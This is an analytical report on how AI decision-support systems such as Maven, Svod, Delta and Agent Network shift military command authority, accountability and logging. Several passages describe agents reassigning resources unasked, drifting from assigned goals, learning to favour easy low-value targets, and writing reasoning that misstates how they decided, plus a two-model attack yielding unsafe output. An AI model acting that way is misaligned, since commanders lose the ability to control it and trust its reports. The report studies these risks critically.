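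Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, give the software to junior commanders. In their imagined battle of 2028, algorithms propose places to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals and issue orders. Jensen and Kwon suggest that a soldier could eventually state the commander's intent directly to a swarm of drones, as long as the algorithm and the soldier shared enough reference points to understand it the same way. Their main condition is education, because officers who have studied the same cases need fewer words to understand one another. They want the army to record that shared knowledge as data for the machines.

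### Why the same software could move decisions up

The network that delivers analysis to a company commander also delivers the company's drone video to the brigade. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Major Wayne Culbreth, who develops AI decision tools for tactical commanders, writes that the two commanders may therefore be looking at nearly the same map and video. The brigade commander has a staff of 150 to interpret them, while the company commander has a deputy who is probably organising supplies, a first sergeant who is moving casualties, and a radio operator.

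Brigade staff can also type instructions straight to a company commander or even a platoon leader. Culbreth worries that senior officers will start to act as "general squad leaders". An overloaded captain might not resist much, since the people watching from the brigade have more time to think.

Summaries of papers by US officers in Air University's *Mission Command* describe how AI could lead senior commanders to take over decisions from their subordinates. Captain Stephanie Albanese argues that once AI gives every level the same information at the same moment, senior commanders have less need to rely on a subordinate's initiative. Major Salvatore Corrado thinks they will intervene when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, eroding trust until subordinates stop making decisions on their own. Captain Elizabeth McLamb thinks the same networks could support delegation, but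 only if senior commanders explicitly hand over authority and resist taking it back. The summaries present arguments but no measurements of how often any of this happens.

There are also good reasons to decide some things centrally. Kott points out that long-range missiles and cyber attacks launched from thousands of miles apart can converge on a single target, and that someone at a higher level has to coordinate them. A central site can also run models too large for a laptop. Kaushal, who expects initiative to move downward, still calls the argument for an "all-empowered theater commander" coherent, but he objects that such a commander does well only while everything works.

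Both camps agree that the software can support either centralized or decentralized command, and Matei and Reed concede that it may tempt leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. The camps disagree about how senior officers will behave once they can see everything.

Captain Theo Lipsky suggests a third outcome in the Modern War Institute's series of essays. If every company commander consults the same model, the army may centralise its decisions in the model while its orders still describe decentralised command. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, would make this worse. Suppose ten captains in ten valleys each have full authority to strike, and all accept the same model's reading of netted vehicles. Their judgments would not be independent, and possibly none of the captains would be using what they can see from the hillside.

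### Who gained authority in the American and Russian cases

Advocates of AI decision-support systems often cite the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that adopted Palantir's AI decision-support platform, the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well, and it took about two years of development to reach this result.

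The figure covers only the number of staff, not who approved strikes in either year, and nobody in this case is known to have gained or lost the right to approve one. A corps is also near the top of the army's levels of command. If 20 people can do the work, the army could put such a team in a division or brigade and let its commander approve more strikes, or it could leave the team at the corps and have it supervise more closely. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters above the corps, had licences for Maven, so the software also gives more analysis to the people who already had the most authority.

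Russia's Svod is a more direct test because slow, centralised command was part of the reason for building it. Svod combines satellite images, drone reconnaissance and other reports on a shared map that officers can open on a computer or tablet. UNIAN's *Росія планує за допомогою ШІ поліпшити тактику на фронті*, which relays an analysis by Forbes, describes front-line officers who could not take the tactical decisions needed to win individual battles. It attributes this to a doctrine of detailed orders and the inexperience of many junior officers. Russia planned to start equipping units with Svod in April 2026 and to reach all branches of the armed forces by September.

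According to the same Forbes analysis, quoted in Lenta.ru's *В США заговорили о российской ИИ-системе для управления боевыми действиями* (2026), Svod is expected to allow some tactical flexibility while the centre keeps control. In TASS's *Russia’s Svod system keeps troops informed*, Russian Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin similarly says that even enlisted soldiers can use Svod, but that only commanders take decisions and issue combat orders. When a target appears in the system, he says, the commander chooses the weapon. Shcherbinin does not specify that commander's level, so his account does not show whether any decisions have moved to lower levels of command.

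Outside analysts mostly agree that Svod's purpose is to provide information. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* concludes that the software mainly filters data and ranks targets, and that its value depends on whether its communications survive. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* notes that an earlier Russian system, promoted with similar claims, went into production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. In TASS's *Ukraine uses AI to interfere with Russian military systems*, Shcherbinin still names wider use across the levels of command as the next goal, so the rollout seems unfinished.

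The larger obstacle may be political. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* argues that the Kremlin treats initiative at lower levels as a potential threat, rewards senior officers for compliance and accepts slow decisions as a result. Russian sergeants also lack the training and delegated authority of their Western counterparts. If this is right, a Russian lieutenant with Svod will know more than before and still wait for an order. Analysts have similar doubts about China. Some Chinese military writers want to use technology to push authority down to the lowest levels, but the army, in its self-criticism, admits to lacking confidence in junior officers' ability to handle uncertainty.

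### Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine's Delta is the best-observed of these systems because reporters have watched it in use. It puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared digital map. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an underground regimental command post where the software flagged a running Russian soldier. A duty officer entered the coordinates, and a marker that every nearby unit could see appeared on the map. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. After the first missed, the officer sent the location and a video to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

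Before Delta, the same information went to artillery units through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often disappeared before they were finished. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that the time between reporting an enemy position and firing the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

The duty officer could clearly bring in other units without waiting for a long series of calls, but it is harder to say whether this amounted to new authority. Standing orders may already have allowed any unit in the area to attack an identified Russian soldier. If so, Delta only let units use their existing authority faster. The article does not describe what approval the other two teams needed.

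Delta also strengthens higher headquarters. Its Mission Control module lets them assign zones of responsibility, manage drones' flight paths and coordinate flights with electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). NextGen Defense reports that commanders can see all drone crews in real time without paper reports. The same platform therefore lets a regiment call on its neighbours directly while a headquarters supervises both.

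Ukrainian accounts of command style are also mixed. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), the armed forces' chief sergeant argues for mission command over detailed orders. But easternbrief's *One Army, Two Generals* relays an anonymous army source's complaint that the commander-in-chief wanted to control everything down to the location of a trench. This is thin evidence, and if the complaint is accurate, it describes a general's habit that does not depend on Delta, since a general can issue coordinates for infantry positions without it.

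In Gaza, Israel used target-generating systems including Gospel and Lavender. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, cites reports that people made some targeting decisions in as little as 20 seconds and in practice confirmed only that the target was male. Other press reports say that less senior officers gained wider powers to approve strikes.

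These are separate changes with different causes. If less senior officers received the right to approve strikes, their superiors, not the software, gave it to them and could have refused. Commanders also decide how long a review must last. The software can supply more candidate targets than a slower process could handle. An officer can review six targets an hour at ten minutes each, or 180 at 20 seconds each. A force that wants to strike everything on a long list has to shorten the reviews, add reviewers or both, and lowering the rank required for approval is one way to add reviewers. It seems plausible that superiors granted the wider powers partly because the lists were long, but the reports do not establish this. They could have granted the same powers because they had decided to fight more aggressively, with or without AI.

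### When neighbouring companies get different recommendations

Delegation has a drawback even if every captain is competent. Suppose four neighbouring companies can all see the netted vehicles on the shared map, and each may strike them without asking permission. The vehicles are in fact farm trucks. Each company uses its own system, which has an independent 10% chance of mistaking the trucks for launchers, and each captain follows the system's recommendation.

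The chance that all four systems get it right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases at least one company strikes, so the farmers face more than three times the risk that a single company would pose. Thresholds create the same problem, because when every company can reach a target, its safety depends on the company with the lowest threshold for striking.

If all four companies used the same model and data, the risk would return to 10%, because they would all be right or wrong together. But this is the hidden centralisation that Lipsky warns about, and one flaw in the model would affect every valley at once.

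Different recommendations can also cause trouble when nobody has made a mistake. One company may want to follow the vehicles to a hidden depot while its neighbour prepares to destroy them, or a patrol may be walking towards the netting as the neighbour's drone takes off.

Defenders of delegation consider some of these differences justified. Two companies may act differently because one has seen children near the vehicles and the other has seen a launch tube. Imposing one answer from headquarters would make them consistent, but that answer might be wrong. Defenders propose three remedies for the harmful differences, each addressing a different part of the problem.

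Shared intent helps resolve conflicts of purpose. If the brigade commander has ordered units to stop missile fire on the city tonight, the company that hoped to follow the vehicles knows that destroying them matters more. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wants senior officers to explain how they expect units to fight and what result they want, partly because a headquarters that transmits less is harder to find. The US Army expects soldiers two levels down to remember the commander's intent without looking it up. But intent does not help with disputes over facts. Two captains can both want to stop the missiles and still disagree about whether there are any under the netting.

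Limits on delegated powers keep doubtful cases with higher commanders. For example, an order could let company commanders strike vehicles that are visibly firing but require the battalion's approval for anything concealed or close to houses. Culbreth wants the software's permissions to match the levels of control the army intends. The limits would then restrict senior officers too, so a brigade officer could not casually type orders to a platoon. However, the more cases an order reserves for higher levels, the less it helps a company that has lost its link to them.

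The third remedy is deconfliction, or keeping units' actions apart in space, time or radio frequency. If a boundary divides the valley and only the company on the farmers' side may strike there, the farmers' risk falls from 34% to 10%, even though the four systems still disagree. In Delta, a unit can check when a target was first spotted, how often it has been attacked and by whom. According to CSIS, Russian drone units, which compete for frequencies and regularly jam one another, can now reserve frequencies and plan routes with fire-control software called Groza.

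Most of these tools need a working network, but one of the best reasons to delegate decisions is that the network may be cut. Companies therefore need to learn rules beforehand, such as striking only inside their own boundary until the link returns. Under that rule, launchers that drive across the boundary may escape.

### Evidence that would settle the direction

Matei and Reed propose measuring how much data arrives, how long it takes to process, how fast a decision follows and how often commanders adopt the recommendations. These measures would help an army improve its software, but all four could improve even while a general took over every decision. A high adoption rate could also come either from good recommendations or from captains who no longer question them.

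A better test would record, for each strike, who had authority to approve it under the written orders, who actually approved it and whether a higher headquarters stepped in. Researchers could compare the records from before and after a unit received the software. They would also need records from similar units without it, because new orders or heavier fighting in the same months could produce the same change.

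Counting approvals could give a misleading picture of whether authority has moved down. Suppose a division approves 80 strikes on large targets in a month and its battalions approve 20 on small ones, or 20% of the total. New software then finds 60 more small targets, which the battalions also strike. Their share rises to 50% (80 of 160), although no commander has gained any power. The comparison has to be between targets of the same kind. Authority would have moved down if battalions began to approve strikes on large targets. It would have moved up, whatever the orders said, if brigade officers sent more instructions to platoons during fights or overruled more captains acting within their powers.

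Exercises could supply evidence missing from the records of a working network. McDermott asks whether armies test what happens when communications collapse and reports from the front contradict the digital picture. Cutting the link without warning during an exercise would show whether captains used their formal authority or waited for the connection to return. Lipsky proposes giving units models that hallucinate and grading leaders on whether they notice. If captains in several companies all accepted the same hallucinated launchers as real, that would support his third outcome, in which captains approve decisions but rely on the model's judgment.

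## The concern that AI spreads decisions across a network without anyone choosing it

Project Ploughshares argues that decision-support systems influence commanders without formally replacing them, and that human control could erode through many small changes in how staffs frame, speed up and carry out decisions. It worries that officers of every rank could end up like a captain who has the authority to refuse a strike but approves every one that a model recommends. Because these changes don't alter any orders, nobody has to consider whether they are a good idea.

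A general who delegates authority by order can take it back. But if software has gradually narrowed the general's choices, the general may not realise they have lost any authority.

### How queries, rankings and options settle part of a decision

Richard and colleagues argue that an agent acquires a decision right when it chooses which sources to query. In the example of the vehicles under netting, the staff started at even odds that they were launchers, and a drone image with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised the probability to 0.90. Suppose a civil affairs team has also reported that farmers in the valley park under nets in summer, and that this report is four times as likely if the vehicles are trucks. Including the report lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69, so a commander with a threshold of 0.80 should hold fire. An agent that chooses whether to query the civil affairs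 team therefore determines whether the commander's threshold is met.

An agent that searches the drone archive and the radio intercepts but skips the civil affairs files will give the commander 0.90. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission, because the number is correct for the evidence the agent used. In another constructed case from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a common operating picture for a group of ships. It both identifies gaps in the picture and picks the sensors to fill them, so any gap it fails to recognise stays open.

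Ranking can matter even when every candidate is a lawful target. Suppose a system lists 200 targets overnight, 50 missile launchers and 150 military supply trucks. An officer who spends ten minutes on each can review 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the system ranks by military value, all 48 will be launchers. If it ranks by how easily staff can confirm a target, and trucks on an open road are easier to confirm, all 48 will be trucks. The officer applies the same standard in both cases and may refuse several targets, but the ranking determines whether the force attacks launchers or trucks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how the second kind of ranking could arise if developers unintentionally reward a system during training for choosing low-value targets that are easy to confirm.

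The commander then receives a list of options, perhaps an air strike, an artillery strike and a drone strike. The list doesn't include another drone pass, so the commander can ask for one only after thinking of it independently. Project Ploughshares cites researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who warn that people find it hard to choose a path that the system has not presented. It also cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would have a better result. A list that contains only strikes would probably strengthen that tendency.

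Human staffs also filter and rank information. No general reads every report, and the aide who decides which ones the general sees first has always had some influence over the war. Filtering alone therefore cannot prove that a commander has lost authority. But a general can ask an intelligence officer why a report is missing, and can replace an officer who keeps leaving things out. With software, a contractor may have set the ranking weights before the war began, and the same weights may apply in every headquarters that uses the product. The concern is much stronger if nobody in the chain of command knows the weights than if the commander chose them.

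Richard and colleagues suggest that when people approve almost every recommendation, it is a warning sign that the system has in effect taken over the decision. They add that approval rates also rise when a system becomes more reliable, so the rate is hard to interpret. If 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error approves 95%, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. A third reviewer who refuses 5% at random has the same approval rate as the first. To tell them apart, an army has to record which recommendations people refused and why, and then find out which recommendations were wrong.

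### Three constructed cases

In the case that Richard and colleagues call "Initiative or insubordination", software coordinates headquarters at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. When the situation changes, it reorders priorities and reassigns resources without waiting for a request. Suppose it redirects the drone from the netted vehicles to watch a bridge. The software may be working as intended, having received intelligence that the enemy is about to cross there, or it may have misread an order to protect the supply route as an order to watch every bridge along it.

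The commander sees the same reassignment either way. Lower headquarters then change their tasks to fit, so a misreading at the top can reach a captain as an ordinary order. The researchers conclude that decision rights have passed to the software by default, because reordering priorities is a form of control.

An army could require a person to approve important reassignments, but it would have to define "important" in advance. For example, an agent might propose transferring a maintenance unit between support areas, and also propose pulling away the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A rule that lets the agent reassign single units without approval would allow both.

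"Three cooks, one broth" describes three subagents that return sound plans that contradict each other. The important change for accountability is that an orchestrating agent now combines the plans, which staff officers used to do in conversation. An army that automates those conversations loses a check, probably one it never listed as anyone's duty. If the combined plan fails, the people who reviewed the three parts can each correctly show that their part was sound.

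The third case, "The buck stops at the boundary", begins when a national system with its own rules and chain of authorisation joins a coalition network. In the scenario, this changes who exchanges information with whom without any national authority having had a say, though engineers may regard the connection as routine. It also makes the list of connected systems that testers certified out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that the system's old boundary marked what each nation had to answer for. The connection gives partners a more consistent picture but makes it harder for each government to tell which part of that picture it is responsible for.

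All three are reasoned scenarios, not field results. The closest experiments the researchers cite come from outside military command. In some, agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks. In another, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two apparently safe models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This result supports the narrower point that testing parts separately can miss a fault in the whole, but it does not estimate how often a military planner would fail, because the attacker was trying to cause a failure.

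### Agent Network

The United States is already building a similar system, called Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents turn findings from intelligence and operational systems into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir's command-and-control work, which also underlies the Maven Smart System, and on Lumbra's software for coordinating agents.

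The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. The release contains no test results, fielding dates or names of AI models, and does not explain how the agents rank options, what happens to the options they discard, or what the system records.

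The department's assurance could be true without resolving the concern. If agents reduce 300 detections to three options and a commander chooses one, a person has selected the target, but the agents have already ruled out 297 detections. Whether this is a problem depends on the ranking rules and who approved them, neither of which the department has disclosed.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official on the wider use of agents in the department, where staff can now build their own. The official, who does not work on Agent Network, was enthusiastic but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. This is one person's impression, but it fits the worry that influence can spread faster than anyone records it.

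US targeting doctrine may eventually allow more than Agent Network does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

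### Approval of targets in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, should be the best place to check these assurances against practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite Iran as the most recent operational use of AI decision-support systems, and add that Maven reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon used AI-powered systems in operations in Iran and Venezuela.

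In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statement covers the department's AI as a whole and does not identify who approved any AI-assisted target in Iran, that person's rank, or what they saw before approving it.

The Pentagon also announced an investigation into the strike on the elementary school in Minab, but the announcement is not a finding about AI or about any officer. For the investigation to help answer the question here, investigators would need to establish more than whose name was on the approval. They would also need to establish whether software had put the site on a list or raised its rank, and whether anyone who reviewed the target could have seen the old note that the building was a school.

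Until findings of that kind are public, the campaign is weak evidence for either side. Critics cannot show from these statements that software decided which sites US forces struck, and outsiders cannot check the Pentagon's assurance that people did.

### Command responsibility and the problem of many contributors

In ordinary military usage, a commander is responsible for everything the command does or fails to do. Superiors can dismiss a commander for a serious failure without proving a crime. AI does not change responsibility in this sense, so a commander who blamed the software would still answer for the failure.

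Command responsibility in international criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, but customary international law contains a similar rule.

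This law is a poor fit for an error in a query or a ranking. It requires that a person under the commander committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. An operator who honestly mistakes farm trucks for launchers will usually lack the intent that a war crime requires. The commander may also have had no reason to know that the agent skipped the civil affairs files. A commander who had seen repeated reports of such mistakes and kept using the system unchanged would have a much weaker defense. Commanders are also directly responsible for strikes they order, but an honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a crime in that case either.

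Political theorists call the remaining difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Suppose a developer, a data manager, an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer handle a target in turn, and each has an independent 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody later catches. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. All five may have met a reasonable standard for their own work, but no one had the job of limiting the combined risk.

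Press accounts of Minab describe a similar case, in which an analyst's note about the school never reached the planners. Everyone involved might be able to say they did their own job. The accounts do not establish that an AI recommendation played any part, and the problem can arise without one. But AI could add contributors who are hard to find afterwards, such as whoever chose the training data or wrote an agent's instructions.

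Project Ploughshares warns that spreading decision authority across networked units can blur responsibility. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would make clear whom to ask about an engagement, but it could be unfair, since the designated officer might have had 20 seconds to review the target, as in some of the reported reviews in Gaza, and no way to see what the software had left out. The proposal is more convincing when combined with another of their recommendations, that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. However, such review takes time, and armed forces buy these systems in large part to save time.

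### Whether US policy covers decision support

Project Ploughshares argues that debate about military AI has concentrated on whether machines will make lethal decisions on their own. Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim that the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023, does not extend to decision-support systems. NOTUS supports part of their claim, reporting that the directive does not cover how forces use and test AI.

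The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which formally excludes AI agents. But it does not mention decision support, and the definition does not settle what should happen when an agent determines what those individuals see.

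The deadline for updating the directive was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that it was due that week. News coverage up to early December appears to contain no reissued directive. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports action in Congress, but a panel's approval does not make a rule law.

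The White House memorandum could also lead to new rules for decision support. It ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. Either could apply to software that only makes recommendations, even if the directive continues to cover only weapons.

Calling decision support "uncovered" is therefore a little too strong, because the law of war, the rules of engagement and targeting doctrine apply to a strike whether or not software proposed the target. A 2021 Pentagon memo also set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. But there seems to be no binding requirement written for decision support, and there is some evidence that this matters.

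The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the 10 projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. However, four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The director of the review said the tenets were not rules. The division that helps teach them had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

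Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a targeting tool cannot promise that someone will notice when its rankings change.

### What a log would have to record

Defenders of these systems can reply that one named person still approves each strike, and that software leaves better records than people do. This reply has considerable merit. When an analyst in an older headquarters glanced at a photograph and put it aside, usually nobody wrote down why, and radio calls between headquarters often left only a line in a notebook. A digital system can record every query and every change to a list, so an investigator might learn more about a strike in 2026 than about one in 1991.

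The reply holds only if the log covers the steps before the approval. Critics already accept that an officer approved the strike, so a record of the officer's name and the time adds little. For the netted vehicles, the log would have to contain at least:

- the sources that the system queried, and those it could have queried but did not;
- the detections that fell below the confidence threshold, and who set the threshold;
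- the full ranked list and the weights that produced it;
- the options that the commander saw, in their original order, and any that the system generated and dropped;
- each change of priority and each handover between agents, with the person whose authority covered it;
- what the approving officer opened and for how long, and what the officer refused and why.

Some of this is technically difficult. Richard and colleagues explain that a run's record can show which actions an agent took and which stored information it used, but not which piece of information caused the result. To find the cause, an investigator has to rerun the case with something changed. For example, the planner might recommend a strike in 92 of 100 runs without the civil affairs report, but in only 15 of 100 with it. The investigator needs many runs because a planner's recommendations vary from run to run, as in "Two staffs,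 two plans". Even then, the reruns reproduce only the exchanges that the log captured.

Each item in an agent's memory needs a source label from the start. If an agent stores its guess that the vehicles belong to a missile brigade without marking it as a guess, a later user may take it for an observation. Richard and colleagues find that developers rarely record where each stored item came from, and nobody can reliably add the information after the strike.

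Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the reasoning that a system writes out in ordinary language. This would help a reviewer follow a recommendation, but the text may not accurately describe how the system reached it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models assessed other agents' records. When researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the models' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the record of what an agent queried and changed than to its explanation.

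A complete log preserves the evidence but doesn't give the commander more time, so it could still come too late to help the farmers. It also can't show who was responsible for a task that nobody was assigned. If the reruns establish that the missing civil affairs report decided the matter, the investigator will ask who was responsible for the agent's list of sources. There will be an answer only if the force gave someone that job before the strike, along with the authority to change the list.

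## The case for one shared platform and common standards among allies

A force can put one of its officers in charge of an agent's list of sources, but it can't do this for an ally's system. If Ally A's system reports missile launchers under the netting and Ally B's reports farm trucks, the coalition commander may be unable to find out which files either system searched, or what each country's annotators meant by "launcher". Some officials and researchers think that most conflicts between allied systems come from mismatches in data, labels and documentation. If they are right, allies could prevent many conflicts by agreeing on common standards, without waiting for better models.

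Major General Lynch took this view when he presented his scenario of two contradictory reports, arguing that NATO's path to an advantage in intelligence "runs primarily through governance", Breaking Defense reported. Each of the 32 members writes its own rules for AI, decides how much to tell the others about how it uses AI, and keeps its own classification system. Lynch expects that the next three years will determine whether NATO agrees on standards before the technology outpaces them.

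### Lynch's proposed standards

Lynch wants allies to agree on metadata, model documentation, attribution and confidence thresholds. Metadata is the information attached to an image or report, such as which sensor produced it, when, and what software has processed it. If allies used a common metadata scheme, software that combines their reports could recognise when reports from two countries describe the same drone image and avoid counting it twice.

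Model documentation would describe a model's training data, labelling conventions and assumptions. Attribution would link each AI product to the model and country that produced it, so a commander who doubts a report can find the right documentation. Thresholds would set the confidence required for each use. Lynch gave no numbers, but allies might agree to send another drone at 0.60, to mark "probable launchers" on the shared map at 0.80 and to nominate a target at 0.95. These numbers would have to refer to observed accuracy, since Ally A's system is right only 75% of the time when its score is 0.90.

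Good documentation would largely answer Lynch's question about which report to use. Suppose past cases show that Ally A's model labels 90% of launchers as launchers but also labels 10% of trucks as launchers. It is therefore nine times as likely to report launchers when the vehicles are launchers as when they are trucks. Ally B's model labels 80% of trucks as trucks but also labels 30% of launchers as trucks, so it is about 2.7 times as likely to report trucks when the vehicles are trucks. If launchers and trucks were equally likely beforehand, the two reports together give odds of 9 to 2.7 in favour of launchers, a probability of 0.77. The commander can use both reports instead of choosing one, and at 0.77 neither ally would strike.

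Now suppose Ally B's model is much weaker, and labels 55% of trucks and 45% of launchers as trucks. Its report hardly counts against Ally A's, so the combined probability is 0.88 and Ally A would strike. The commander receives the same two reports in both cases and can tell the cases apart only by using the documentation.

This calculation assumes that the two models make their errors independently. They probably don't when both analyze the same image, which is another reason for good metadata. The calculation also requires each ally to disclose how often its model fails. Governments may resist that, because an enemy who learned that a model misses 30% of launchers would try to find out which ones it misses.

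Common standards also require shared definitions. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held a webinar on the same problem in May 2026, which Richard (2026) summarised in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*. For example, many intelligence services use "high confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, which a model's confidence score does not measure. An officer who reads a score of 0.95 as "high confidence" may believe that several good sources support the model's conclusion, even if it is based on a single photograph.

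Some of the practical work has begun. Lynch complained that commercial satellite data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". In November, NATO and the US Space Force announced a Global Data Marketplace to speed up purchases of commercial data (NATO, 2026). The marketplace may reduce the workarounds, but allies would still need to agree on how to document the models that analyse the data.

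### Conflicting identities in air defence

Lynch cites air defence as an area where allies have decades of experience with common standards. Air defence units regularly face competing identifications, such as when a frigate's crew considers an aircraft hostile and a missile battery's crew considers it neutral. NATO forces exchange such information over Link 16, a secure data network.

On Link 16, each aircraft that a unit follows becomes a track with its own number. Normally only the unit with the best data reports the track's position, so that one aircraft does not appear as several. Units choose the track's identity from a fixed list that includes friend, assumed friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. If a unit's own identification differs from the one on the network, its equipment alerts the operator, who can report the difference. The units then compare their evidence, often by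 voice. The orders for the operation name in advance an officer with the authority to settle the matter, who can send a command that changes the identity across the network.

Under the air defence procedure, each unit must say that it disagrees, and the disagreement goes to someone whose job is to resolve it. Lynch's commander has the authority to choose between the two reports but no comparable procedure. Allies could adopt both steps for AI reports before reaching any agreement on how to train models.

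NATO also has a standard for combining identification data, Standardization Agreement (STANAG) 4162. According to public descriptions, it applies Bayes' rule. Each source provides a declaration about an aircraft, for example that it did not answer a coded radio challenge. Operators load tables beforehand that give the probability of that declaration for each type of aircraft. The process combines the declarations with the prior probability for the area and recommends an identity.

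For instance, suppose one aircraft in ten in an area is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. According to the tables, a hostile aircraft is six times as likely as a non-hostile one to stay silent when challenged, and three times as likely to fly outside the civil air routes. A unit that has only the declaration of silence calculates odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 0.40, while a unit that has both declarations calculates 18 to 9, or 0.67. When two units disagree, either one of them lacks a declaration or they have loaded different tables, and their operators can check which.

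The tables serve the same purpose for sensors that Lynch's documentation would serve for AI models. But a radio challenge works in much the same way over Norway as over Turkey, while an image classifier can become less accurate when the landscape changes, and its developer may replace it with a new version next month. Friendly and civilian aircraft also try to identify themselves, whereas a launcher's crew may cover it with netting so that it is mistaken for something else. The precedent shows that allies can agree on a procedure for conflicting identifications, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep accurate tables for dozens of changing models.

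Link 16 also has a drawback that matters for AI. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that a radar must turn its raw echoes into confirmed tracks before sharing them, because raw data would have overwhelmed 1990s computers. The radar discards echoes it cannot identify confidently, even though data from another sensor might have confirmed them.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an aircraft is in a patch of sky, and two radars each receive a faint echo from that patch. Each echo is 30 times as likely if an aircraft is there than if not. On its own, each radar raises the odds of an aircraft from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of 0.23, and discards the echo as clutter, so both units report that the patch is empty. If they had shared the raw echoes, the combined odds would have been 900:99, a probability of about 0.90 that an aircraft is there.

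A national model that sends a coalition only the word "truck" discards information in the same way. Common labels would help a commander understand the word but would not recover the image behind it. One of the better arguments for a shared platform is that allies can put the underlying data in one place. According to ECFR, Ukraine's Delta does this for one country's forces, while European armies still run separate command systems, sometimes several within one country.

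### NATO's adoption of Maven

NATO chose an existing American platform. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025) reports that NCIA, the alliance's technology agency, completed the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025. It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. NCIA listed intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses.

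The new system took longer to reach the rest of the alliance. The defence publisher Janes reported that, for technical reasons, NATO did not plan to test Maven officially alongside other systems at its 2025 interoperability exercise. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that SHAPE and a joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands had Maven, and that his own headquarters at Norfolk, Virginia, would start installing it in April or May. He said NATO was in the "foothills" of understanding what Maven could do.

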